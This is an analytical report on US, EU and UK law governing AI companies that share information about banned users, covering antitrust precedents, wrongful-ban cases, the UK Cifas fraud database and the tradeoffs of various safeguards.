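US antitrust law lets an AI company refuse almost any customer for its own reasons, but it restricts agreements between competitors to refuse the same customer. The Supreme Court has let competitors warn each other about customers who cheat, but it has ruled against competitors that circulated lists of businesses they wanted to punish. These cases involved goods such as cement, lumber and dresses, so applying them to banned AI users involves some guesswork.

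### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements between separate parties, so it doesn't apply when Anthropic bans a user on its own, even if the ban is a mistake. Section 2, which covers monopolies, can apply to a company acting alone, but no single developer controls the supply of advanced AI.

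Almost every business agreement restrains trade, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two tests they normally use. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that once the agreement is proven, the court doesn't ask whether it did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

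The test a court applies can decide the case. Suppose four AI companies agree to refuse to serve a security firm because they believe it is helping criminals. Under the rule of reason, they could present their evidence and argue that the refusal did not harm competition, but that evidence wouldn't help them if the court treated the agreement as illegal per se. A private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses, so if the firm had lost $2 million in business, the companies could owe it $6 million.

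### Warnings about customers

In *Cement Manufacturers*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1925 on a trade association of 19 cement companies. The companies often sold to builders under contracts that each covered one job, such as a road. The manufacturer promised all the cement the job needed at a maximum price. The builder could take less, or none, and paid less if the market price fell. A dishonest builder could sign with several manufacturers, each for the full amount. If prices rose, the builder could demand several times as much cement as the job needed, all at the old price.

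A manufacturer couldn't detect this padding from its own contracts alone, so the companies reported each contract, with the customer's name and address, to the association, which sent inspectors to the building sites. In 1920 it found 1,392 contracts that builders had padded by more than 3.5 million barrels in total. The manufacturers partly cancelled 978 of these, cutting 2,014,653 barrels.

The companies also sent in monthly reports on customers whose bills were at least two months overdue. These listed each customer's name, address and debt, along with any explanation, such as a dispute over the bill.

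The Court found both exchanges lawful. The companies had not agreed to refuse the extra cement or to deny credit to late payers, and each was free to act on the information or ignore it. The figures support this: the companies left about 30% of the padded contracts alone and never cancelled over 40% of the excess cement. The Court also said the exchange would be lawful even if most sellers acted on what they learned.

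Eleven years earlier, in *Eastern States Lumber*, the U.S. Supreme Court had condemned a list much like the cement companies' reports. Associations of retail lumber dealers in seven states and the District of Columbia circulated the names of wholesalers who had sold, or tried to sell, directly to consumers whom the dealers regarded as their own customers. The dealers had no agreement to stop buying from the listed wholesalers, and the associations didn't punish anyone who continued.

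The Court inferred a conspiracy anyway, because it thought the only plausible purpose of regularly sending out the names was to get other dealers to stop buying from those wholesalers. One dealer could stop buying from a wholesaler it considered unfair, but it couldn't join with others to persuade dealers who had no complaint of their own to do the same.

The different purposes of the two exchanges best explain the different results. The cement companies were protecting themselves from customers who demanded goods they had no right to, while the lumber dealers were trying to stop wholesalers from competing with them.

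A list of people banned for building ransomware is closer to the cement companies' reports, because it targets misuse. But the 1925 decision doesn't fully cover it. A builder whose padded contract was cut could still get the cement the job needed, and a late payer could still offer cash, whereas a banned AI user may lose a service completely. The cement companies were also preventing fraud against themselves, while AI companies would mainly be protecting other people. The Court didn't consider whether that purpose would justify an exchange of names.

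### A boycott run by competitors

The defendants in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC*, a 1941 U.S. Supreme Court case, admitted to a boycott. They included 176 makers of women's clothing whose competitors copied their designs and sold the copies for less. The designs had no copyright or patent protection, so the Guild's members agreed not to sell to any shop that stocked copies.

The Guild built an elaborate system to enforce this. Its staff inspected shops, and its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy and heard appeals. It sent manufacturers white cards naming the shops that cooperated and red cards naming those that didn't. Auditors checked the members' books, and the Guild fined one member $1,500 for breaking the rules. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because the Guild had threatened to cut off their supplies. The members could make that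 threat because they sold over 60% of women's clothing in the higher price range.

The Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order to stop the boycott. The Guild had offered evidence that the system was necessary and benefited workers and consumers, but the FTC had refused to hear much of it. The Court agreed that the evidence was irrelevant. It said that even if copying had been unlawful in every state, the manufacturers could not have joined in a boycott to suppress it.

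An appeals court had left more room for joint action. Judge Learned Hand thought competitors might be allowed to jointly refuse to deal with someone to defend themselves against a crime, a civil wrong or a breach of contract. That rule would help AI companies, since people who misuse a model usually break its terms of service and sometimes commit a crime. The Supreme Court's opinion gives the companies much less support, but it emphasised that the Guild was trying to destroy a competing kind of business. A ransomware gang doesn't compete with AI developers, so it isn't clear that the Court would have treated a joint refusal to serve criminals the same way.

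### When exclusion is illegal per se

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that depended on private telephone lines to members of the New York Stock Exchange. The lines gave his firms immediate prices for securities that traded outside the Exchange. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered its members to disconnect the lines, without warning Silver or telling him why. By Silver's account, one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other lost much of its business.

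In *Silver* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court called this a group boycott that would be illegal per se unless another law justified it. The Exchange's members had promised on joining to obey its orders, and the Court treated that promise as enough of an agreement, even though they hadn't agreed among themselves to exclude Silver in particular. Their willingness to keep trading with Silver in other ways was not a defense.

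If AI companies promised to follow every ban reported through an exchange, a court could find that they had agreed to refuse people they had never discussed. Letting a banned security firm keep an ordinary chatbot account might not be a defence if the firm had lost a restricted capability it needed to compete.

The Exchange argued that a federal law on securities trading required it to regulate its members. The Court accepted that such a law could justify joint exclusions, but only where they were necessary for the law to work. It found no such justification for excluding Silver without giving him reasons or a chance to respond. AI companies would have a weaker argument, because the accord they signed at the White House in September is voluntary. If Congress required them to apply a vetting standard, they could at least argue that following it was necessary to obey the law.

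The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled one member, Pacific Stationery, without notice or explanation. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the usual prices, but it lost its share of the profits. In 1978, that share was about $10,000, just over 0.1% of Pacific's sales of about $7.6 million.

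The Court decided that an expulsion of this kind is illegal per se only if the group has market power or exclusive control of something businesses need in order to compete. Otherwise the rule of reason applies. Whether the group followed a fair procedure doesn't affect whether an exclusion is illegal per se.

The Court noted that the boycotts it had held illegal per se generally put competitors at a disadvantage. Many cut off something the victim needed, and most had no plausible benefit for competition. But a boycott could be illegal per se without all these features, and the Court admitted that the boundary was uncertain. A 1998 decision limited the per se rule to agreements among direct competitors, which would include an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI.

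Those two companies and Google supply many of the strongest models, so they would probably have market power if they acted together. Businesses need those models for some tasks but not others. In July 2026, a penetration-testing firm that needed browser exploits would have had no good open-weight substitute if all three companies had refused it, while a firm that needed ordinary code review could have downloaded one. As open-weight models improve, an excluded firm will find it harder to prove that it needs a restricted capability from these companies, so a joint refusal will carry less legal risk.

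### Four arrangements for AI companies

AI companies could cooperate in four main ways. The risk levels in this table are inferences from the cases, and a court could disagree.

| Arrangement | What the companies agree to do | Closest precedent | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared technical signs | Report methods of attack without naming users | Cement companies' fraud reports | Low, if reports leave out prices and business plans |
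| Shared names, independent decisions | Report banned users and the reasons; each company investigates for itself | Cement companies' reports, or the lumber dealers' list if the aim is to exclude competitors | Moderate, depending on purpose and actual practice |
| Common standard | Apply the same minimum vetting criteria | Standards set by trade associations | Moderate, and higher if the criteria shut out competitors |
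| Agreed shared ban | Refuse anyone another member has banned | The Guild's red cards and the Stock Exchange's order | High |

**Technical signs.** If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a way around safeguards, both companies can still choose whom to serve, so the exchange does little to restrain trade. The main danger is that the warning may also include sensitive business information, such as what a large customer pays or when a new model will come out. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the government continued to focus on exchanges of such information early this year. A lawyer can usually remove these details without making the warning less useful. The cement association had a lawyer at every meeting and kept complete transcripts, which contained no discussion of current prices.

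A company that receives names should be able to show that it decided independently how to treat them. Suppose three companies each receive reports on the same 100 people. If one bans 60 of them after a review, another bans 35, and the third asks half of them for more information, their records look like those of the cement companies. If all three ban everyone within minutes, a plaintiff can argue that they had an unspoken agreement. The speed wouldn't prove an agreement, since the evidence against all 100 might be strong, but the companies would have to explain how they reviewed it so quickly.

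Companies can reduce the risk by reporting facts instead of recommending a refusal, and by never penalising a member that keeps serving a listed user. Lantern already lets each member decide for itself. The risk also depends on why people are listed. If AI companies began to list businesses for reselling access cheaply, or researchers for publishing unflattering tests of a model, the list would look much more like the lumber dealers' list.

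Competitors often set standards together, and courts normally judge those standards under the rule of reason. A common minimum for vetting would help safety by stopping companies from attracting customers with easier checks, but a plaintiff could attack that limit on competition. A clause forbidding companies to relax their existing checks would protect the public better but increase the legal risk, because it would restrict competition more.

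Safety may not be a sufficient defence. A respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which professional engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected that argument. The respondent thought the decision might prevent courts from accepting an unrelated benefit, such as safety, as an excuse for harm to competition.

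AI companies would therefore do better to show that a standard helps competition. If they all accepted the same portable credential, for example, a customer could switch between them without repeating the identity check. They might also argue that nobody could safely offer the most dangerous capabilities without common checks. In a case about college football, the Court accepted that competitors may need some joint rules for their product to exist. This argument is weak for the models they sell now, because Anthropic and OpenAI already offer restricted capabilities under different rules.

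The criteria could also protect established customers from new competitors. Anthropic's one-year registration rule would do this if every company adopted it. A credential that every company required would be even riskier if the issuer could refuse it for poor reasons. In a 1961 case, a burner maker complained that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for burners that lacked a trade association's seal of approval, and the Supreme Court held that this was a valid claim of an illegal boycott. Published criteria linked to the danger of each capability would be easier to defend, especially if applicants could meet them in more than one way.

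If AI companies promised to follow each other's bans, the agreement would work much like the Guild's red cards. If someone banned for attacking hospitals sued, the companies would probably win under the rule of reason. But they couldn't be sure a court would apply that test, and if it didn't, their evidence of the attacks might not matter.

The promise would also add little in clear cases. If the companies shared strong evidence that a user had attacked a hospital, each would probably ban that user anyway. An automatic ban makes the most difference when the evidence is weak and some companies would otherwise not have banned the user, which is also when the user is most likely to be innocent.

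### Criminals, security firms and competing developers

The legal risk depends on whom the companies exclude as well as how they do it. A criminal who wants help with extortion doesn't compete with AI developers, and refusing that person doesn't raise prices or reduce anyone's choice of products. Antitrust plaintiffs usually have to show that an agreement harmed competition, not only that it harmed them, so most malicious individuals would have a poor case under the rule of reason. An honest researcher listed by mistake could fail for the same reason, so antitrust law may not protect individuals well from mistaken listings.

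A security firm may be both a customer and a competitor of an AI company. Anthropic and Google offer their own security tools, Claude Security and CodeMender, so if they jointly banned a firm that sold a scanning tool, they could remove a competitor. Even if they had evidence of misuse, they would be legally safer deciding separately and keeping their sales staff out of the decision.

A joint ban on another AI developer would carry the most legal risk. If US companies agreed to refuse DeepSeek or MiniMax because of distillation, established companies would be acting together against cheaper competitors they accused of copying. The parallel with the Guild isn't perfect, because the Chinese developers allegedly used fraudulent accounts, while the dressmakers' rivals only copied designs the law didn't protect. Still, the 1941 decision gives the US companies little reason to think they may jointly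 punish even unlawful copying.

Developers can respond more safely by each deciding alone to exclude a distiller, or by sharing the signs of fraudulent accounts so that each can protect its own service, as the cement companies did. The antitrust risk grows if they agree on a punishment or use the exchange against developers that have merely built something cheaper. For instance, a start-up that buys answers from several models to compare them with its own might look like a distiller to a company that wants to avoid competition.

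### The state of official guidance

The FTC and the Department of Justice enforce US antitrust law. In 2000 they published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

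On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The FTC first set an April 24 deadline for comments, though the American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, filed on May 21. As of July 1, the agencies were still working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By then, AI companies had gone 19 months without the old safety zones. In November, most experts in the Chamber's survey on AI still thought guidance on safety cooperation would be useful.

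Officials have been more wary of letting competitors coordinate a slower pace of AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive sought antitrust permission for in September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that a week later Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to keep competitors out. A senior US official was less definite and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

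The proposed slowdown has also led to a private lawsuit. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

An agreement to slow development would limit what every customer could buy, so these events are weak evidence of how officials or courts would treat an exchange of information about a ransomware gang. The government could oppose a slowdown and still allow such an exchange, but until it says so, a cautious company lawyer may advise against both.

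### Proposals for reform

Felstead thinks this uncertainty can discourage even cooperation that courts would allow. He suggests changing two federal laws and describes steps the agencies could take without Congress.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, so the security firm in the earlier example could recover $2 million instead of $6 million. But the act doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead would extend it to restrictions that address a specific danger, if the process is open, temporary and subject to review. His proposal is mainly aimed at pauses in AI development. A vetting standard that limits who can buy a capability might need similar wording to qualify.

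The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information for security purposes. Felstead thinks it may already cover some research that AI companies want to share, but he recommends that Congress add AI expressly or pass a separate exemption. The act is best suited to sharing technical signs of threats, since it doesn't authorise boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. It is also an unreliable basis for a permanent exchange, because it lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it the next month for only a short period. Companies would need to confirm that it was in force before relying on it.

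For quicker results, Felstead suggests that the agencies issue new guidelines that explicitly protect AI safety research. Companies could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review, in which they describe a plan and the Department explains how it would apply the law. This takes more work, but it would suit an exchange of names because the companies could set out exactly what they would share and how each would decide. Neither guidelines nor a review would stop private plaintiffs from suing.

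Hardly any of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey wanted Congress to pass an antitrust exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition. Others expected Congress to write a poor rule, or one that new technology would soon make obsolete. Agencies can revise guidance more easily. One expert preferred binding regulation to letting the major AI developers coordinate, arguing that the developers had shown they had little incentive to prevent these dangers.

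The American Antitrust Institute was also cautious in *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* (2026). It recognised that collaborations can bring better products to market sooner, but warned that they can also seriously harm competition.

These objections are strong against a broad exemption. If AI companies could agree on access rules without antitrust risk, they could choose rules that suited their own products and largest customers, then defend them as safety measures. The objections are weaker against sharing evidence of misuse, which the Court allowed in the cement industry a century ago. Guidance could confirm that AI companies may exchange technical signs and evidence about named users as long as each decides for itself. This would remove much of the uncertainty without permitting a boycott. It would be better for Congress to set any vetting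 standard that binds every company, since the companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

### European Union law

AI companies that serve Europe must also follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements whose aim or effect is to restrict competition. Companies can defend such an agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate it. In principle they could defend even a boycott this way, but they would find it difficult to prove that they needed to refuse someone jointly when they could have shared the evidence and decided separately.

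In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Spanish register that let lenders check a borrower's credit history, including missed payments. It held that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, the register doesn't reveal which lenders supplied the information, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. A register of banned AI users could hide which company reported a user and be open to smaller developers. But only a few companies offer the most capable models, so the market might be too concentrated. The companies would then have to show in more detail that the register didn't harm competition, or that its benefits met the conditions for an exception.

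## Wrongful listing and the safeguards against a blacklist

Antitrust law limits what AI companies can agree to do with a list of banned users, but it does little for someone listed by mistake. When the office-supply cooperative expelled Pacific Stationery without notice, an appeals court held that the lack of any procedure made the expulsion illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the antitrust laws "do not themselves impose on joint ventures a requirement of process". Even then, Pacific thought the members had expelled it because of its wholesale business, while the cooperative said Pacific had failed to report a change of owners. A banned AI user who wants to know the reason for the ban, or to respond to it, has to rely on other laws or on the companies' own rules.

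### How one company's mistake spreads

Suppose company A's software misclassifies a penetration tester's exploit code as an attack, and A bans her. A reports the ban and her phone number to an exchange. Company B finds the number among its own accounts and closes hers, and company C rejects her application. She appeals to B, which has no evidence of its own and sends her back to A. If A admits its mistake but forgets to withdraw the report, she regains her account with A but stays shut out of B and C. In the earlier illustration, 59% of legitimate applicants lost access everywhere under the most extreme arrangement, where any refusal binds every company.

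At the moment, someone wrongly banned by one AI developer can usually go to a competitor. In *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, the security blogger chasepd describes losing access to every Anthropic service after what the blogger believes was an automated error. Anthropic also blocked the blogger's phone number, and almost two months after an appeal it had sent only an automated message. The blogger switched to other companies' models. If those companies had received the phone number and copied the ban, the blogger would have lost access to their models too.

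Security researchers are probably the most at risk of being wrongly listed, because their ordinary work resembles an attack. If companies match accounts by name, people with common names are at risk however they behave. Victims of theft are also at risk. In *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a firm that used OpenAI's models for three small website demonstrations suspected that someone had stolen one of its access keys. OpenAI rejected the firm's appeal against the deactivation.

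The danger to political critics is more speculative. During the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic asked a prominent security researcher to help assess Amazon's findings. The Trump administration then portrayed the researcher as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). This label was not a ban, but if officials gave AI companies profiles of attackers, as some proposals recommend, they could include a political critic.

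### Wrongful and disputed AI bans

On June 5, 2026, a fault at OpenAI suspended some users who had done nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake on its status page and restored their access in under three hours, according to the timings in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a similar fault. A reply confirmed that OpenAI had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still locked out to contact support. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a reply suggested that OpenAI may have processed one user's appeal before the general fix, and an appeal is little help if the reviewer trusts the same faulty system that imposed the ban.

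Later that month, OpenAI restored the account of a user quoted in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* and admitted by email that it had deactivated the account incorrectly.

Publicity may speed up a correction, but most users can't attract much of it. Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent software OpenClaw, for "suspicious" activity. dev.ua's *Anthropic temporarily bans OpenClaw creator from accessing Claude* reports that he got his account back a few hours after his post about the suspension went viral. Steinberger works at OpenAI, so some commenters suspected a commercial motive, but an Anthropic engineer said the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw.

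Other cases remain in dispute. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer says OpenAI closed an account on June 21 after the team scanned its own app and servers for vulnerabilities. A recruiter in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive* had been pasting in the CVs of candidates for offensive-security jobs. OpenAI gave both a final rejection. Both explanations are plausible, but only the users' side is public, and some people who complain about a ban will have deserved it.

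Anthropic publishes totals. The most recent come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the oldest from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

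Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at finding them.

The 42,000 reversals are 0.4% of the bans in that half-year, but the error rate could be higher because the owners of about 11 million banned accounts never appealed. Many of them were probably resellers and fraudsters who opened new accounts instead, but if 1% of the 11 million accounts were legitimate, Anthropic wrongly banned another 110,000. The totals also combine bans made for very different reasons. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms, and opening an account from an unsupported location.

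### A fraud list that has run into these problems

British banks, lenders, insurers and phone companies already share a list of suspected fraudsters. It is the National Fraud Database, run by the non-profit Cifas. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a member that wants to search the list must also contribute to it. To record someone, in an entry known as a marker, the member has to meet four conditions:

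1. It has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime.
2. Its evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of Cifas' defined types of case.
4. It has refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud, unless it was obliged to provide the product or the person had already received its full benefit.

The suspicion has to be strong enough to justify a report to the police, but the member doesn't have to make one. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A marker lasts six years from the day the member reports it.

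The member must warn customers in advance that it may share information about fraud, but it doesn't have to tell the person about the marker. The man in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6094969* discovered his marker after another lender delayed an application. Halifax had recorded it in January 2025, about seven months after paying out his mortgage. The ombudsman, who settles disputes between customers and financial firms, let the marker stand because the man's tax documents appeared to have been altered and he wouldn't supply others.

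In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5623832*, a woman said she couldn't offer evidence against reasons she didn't know. The ombudsman agreed that Halifax could have explained more when she complained, but decided the bank had enough evidence for the marker and left it in place.

Someone who wants to challenge a marker first asks Cifas for the data it holds, then complains to the firm that recorded it. If that fails, Cifas will review the case, and the person can also go to the ombudsman. The last resort is a lawsuit, which is expensive. In *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer group Which?, a lawyer told Lipson that removing one client's entry had taken two years.

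Some known errors were easy to avoid. HSBC asked one applicant where he had lived for the past three years, and he gave the address where he had lived for more than four. The bank found a defaulted account at an older address, assumed he had hidden it, and recorded a marker without asking him. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4799801*, the ombudsman's provisional view was that his complaint should succeed. In the same service's *DRN-5574264*, Cynergy Bank admitted listing a man by mistake, but he had already carried the marker for two months.

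Errors also spread to firms that had no complaint of their own. After Virgin Money rejected a man over missing addresses and recorded a marker, his existing bank decided to close his account. The Financial Ombudsman Service concluded in *DRN-4649579* that the marker had never met the criteria. In another case, the credit agency Experian confirmed that it had removed the markers against a man, but a bank then closed one of his accounts because of a marker. When he checked with Cifas, it told him that four entries were still active, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

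Cifas tells its members that a marker is a reason for further checks and shouldn't lead to automatic refusal. Lipson found that many providers were still likely to reject anyone with one. The lawyer in her article also said that banks sometimes profile people by race, and described Nigerian clients whose genuine business money had reached them through informal networks because sterling was hard to obtain. That is one lawyer's experience, but AI companies could make a similar mistake with researchers who share accounts or connections because they have few other ways to get online.

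In 2022–23 the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas and upheld 31% of those it decided. If that rate applied to all of them, about 360 would have succeeded. Cifas called this extremely low compared with the 409,000 cases its members recorded in 2022. That is less than 0.1% of cases, but people can't complain about a marker they haven't discovered, so the true error rate could be much higher. Cifas says the database prevented £1.6 billion of fraud in 2022.

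### What the law would require of an AI list

The EU and the UK regulate lists of people through general data-protection law. The US has no federal equivalent, so the main question there is whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs reports on consumers, would apply.

| | EU | UK | US, if the list counts as consumer reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification for the list | Usually a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests | The same, or preventing crime, which since a 2025 reform needs no such weighing | A purpose the act permits |
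| Notice | Generally within a month, unless it would seriously undermine the list's purpose | Similar, with an exception for preventing crime | When a company refuses someone because of a report |
| Access and correction | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with an investigation usually within 30 days |
| Fully automatic refusals | Restricted if the effects are serious | More widely allowed since 2025, with a right to human review | No general ban |
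| Duration | No longer than necessary | No longer than necessary | Usually seven years for negative information |

Companies would have a good case for listing someone who attacks hospitals. Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* relies on a passage in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest. Chambers' *Blacklisted* (2022) explains that an organisation relying on this interest must still weigh it against the rights of the person listed. The case for listing someone everywhere is weaker if they were banned for reselling cheap access, because they pose less danger to the public.

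Further restrictions apply when a listing accuses someone of a crime. The GDPR lets private bodies handle data about criminal offences only under official control or where the law specifically allows it. UK law makes exceptions for preventing crime and fraud, and Cifas has official status as an anti-fraud organisation. A new AI exchange wouldn't have that status automatically, and in the EU it would have to check each country's rules.

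The exchange might also be legally responsible for the refusals that follow a listing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which lenders relied heavily. If AI companies nearly always refused anyone on a list, a court could apply the same reasoning to the exchange. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to investigate for themselves.

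In the US, an exchange that regularly collects reports on users and passes them to several companies might count as a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. But the act mainly concerns credit, insurance, jobs and personal transactions, so it may not cover an account used for professional security work. It also doesn't cover a company that reports only its own dealings with a customer, so it probably wouldn't apply to a direct tip from OpenAI to Anthropic. California's privacy law lets residents see and correct their data, but it mainly binds for-profit businesses, and the exchange might be a non-profit.

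Even where the act applies, a victim of identity theft may have trouble using it. In 2025, companies gave administrative responses to about 540,800 US complaints because fraud, scams or identity theft kept them from confirming that the person was a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave*. Someone listed because their identity was stolen could similarly fail the identity check needed to appeal.

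The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms stronger rights, including a statement of reasons and a way to challenge a suspension. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the act's first two years. But most AI use may fall outside the act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says only some aspects of Claude.ai are covered. A European Commission spokesperson said officials would have to assess models such as ChatGPT case by case, according to PYMNTS.

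A right to outside review also depends on the reviewer seeing the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms couldn't or wouldn't provide the content the centre needed to review the decision independently.

### Douek's criticism of joint removals

Social media companies faced a similar choice before AI companies did. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised arrangements in which platforms cooperate to remove content or people without adequate oversight. Her main example was a database of terrorist material that large platforms had set up. Only members knew what was in it or who had added each item. If one platform wrongly classified an image as terrorist propaganda, the others were much more likely to remove it too. Removal was voluntary, but small platforms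 rarely had the resources to check each item.

Douek also argued that joint action can make a decision look better supported than it is. A researcher refused by four AI companies seems more suspicious than one refused by a single company, but if three of those companies copied the fourth, only one company examined the case.

She warned that such systems tend to expand. Platforms began with images of child sexual abuse, which are fairly easy to define, then moved on to terrorist content and foreign influence campaigns, where people disagree much more about what belongs. An AI list that began with ransomware gangs could expand in the same way to resellers, and then to researchers who publish ways around a model's safeguards.

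The usual reply, which Douek takes seriously, is that people can easily evade uncoordinated bans. When the messaging app Telegram removed Islamic State accounts, their users moved to an app called Riot, and when Riot acted too, they moved to a smaller one called TamTam. AI companies' misuse reports contain similar cases. Cooperation can also protect innocent users. One man in Poland ran the file-sharing site JustPaste.it alone and couldn't moderate Arabic text. The shared database gave him a more targeted way to find propaganda. Without it, he might have had to remove all Arabic text. A small AI company with no information about attackers might likewise turn away every independent researcher.

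Evasion is a good reason for companies to share evidence but a weaker reason to copy each other's bans, since a company with strong evidence would probably ban the user anyway. Douek would also keep cooperation between platforms, but with independent oversight and, where removals are centralised, a central way to correct them.

### Safeguards and their costs

Limiting the list to serious harm, such as attacks on computer systems or attempts to make biological weapons, would keep out most of the people whom companies ban for minor reasons. Companies could also require a public decision before adding other grounds. However, the list would not warn a company about a reseller with thousands of customers, some of whom may be dangerous. Companies could still share technical signs of the reseller's network without listing a person.

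Requiring stronger evidence also lets some harmful users escape. Suppose a loose standard lists 80 of every 100 harmful users along with 40 innocent people, while a strict one lists 60 harmful users and 5 innocent people. The strict standard spares 35 innocent people but misses 20 more harmful users. It also takes longer to meet, which gives an attacker time to open an account elsewhere. One simple improvement is to ask the person for an explanation, which HSBC failed to do. Another is to require evidence that the account's owner took part. The ombudsman ordered one bank to remove a marker because the bank hadn't shown that the customer was complicit. Cifas records victims of impersonation but clearly marks them as innocent, and an AI exchange could do the same for a firm whose key was stolen.

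Notice of a listing can prompt a malicious user to destroy evidence, change identity or alert accomplices. This danger is greatest while a company is still watching a network, since a user whose account has been banned already knows that something is wrong and learns much less from the notice. A company could therefore delay notice for a fixed period, say 30 days, if a senior reviewer agreed that an investigation needed it. The notice could name the kind of misuse and the dates without explaining how the company detected it. These details would help an attacker a little, but an innocent person needs at least that much to answer the accusation.

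If each company reviews a match with the list before acting on it, one company's mistake no longer spreads automatically, but a dangerous user may keep access during the review. Reviewing 10,000 matches at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Large developers can easily pay for that, but a small host might refuse everyone on the list instead. A company could limit the danger during a review by suspending only the person's access to restricted capabilities and leaving the ordinary service available.

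Appeals can also restore access to harmful users, because they appeal too. Suppose 100 innocent people and 900 harmful users appeal, and reviewers judge 90% of each group correctly. They restore access to 90 innocent people and 90 harmful users. That may be tolerable for ordinary coding help, but not for work on a pandemic virus. The companies could restore basic access first and require much stronger proof before allowing such high-risk work.

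An appeal should go to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and can see the evidence. For this, the companies would have to keep some of the user's conversations, which is a risk to privacy and conflicts with zero data retention. If the appeal succeeds, every company should remove the entry from its copy of the list, and the exchange should check that they have.

An expiry date lets a patient attacker return, but old entries become less reliable as phone numbers change hands. The UK database National Hunter keeps applications for six months if the lender had no concerns and for three years if the lender found an inconsistency, according to Debt Camel. An AI exchange could similarly delete an unconfirmed suspicion after six months and keep a well-proven attack for several years. Once open-weight models match the capability that prompted a listing, the listing no longer protects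 the public from that capability, though it can still keep a proven attacker away from newer models.

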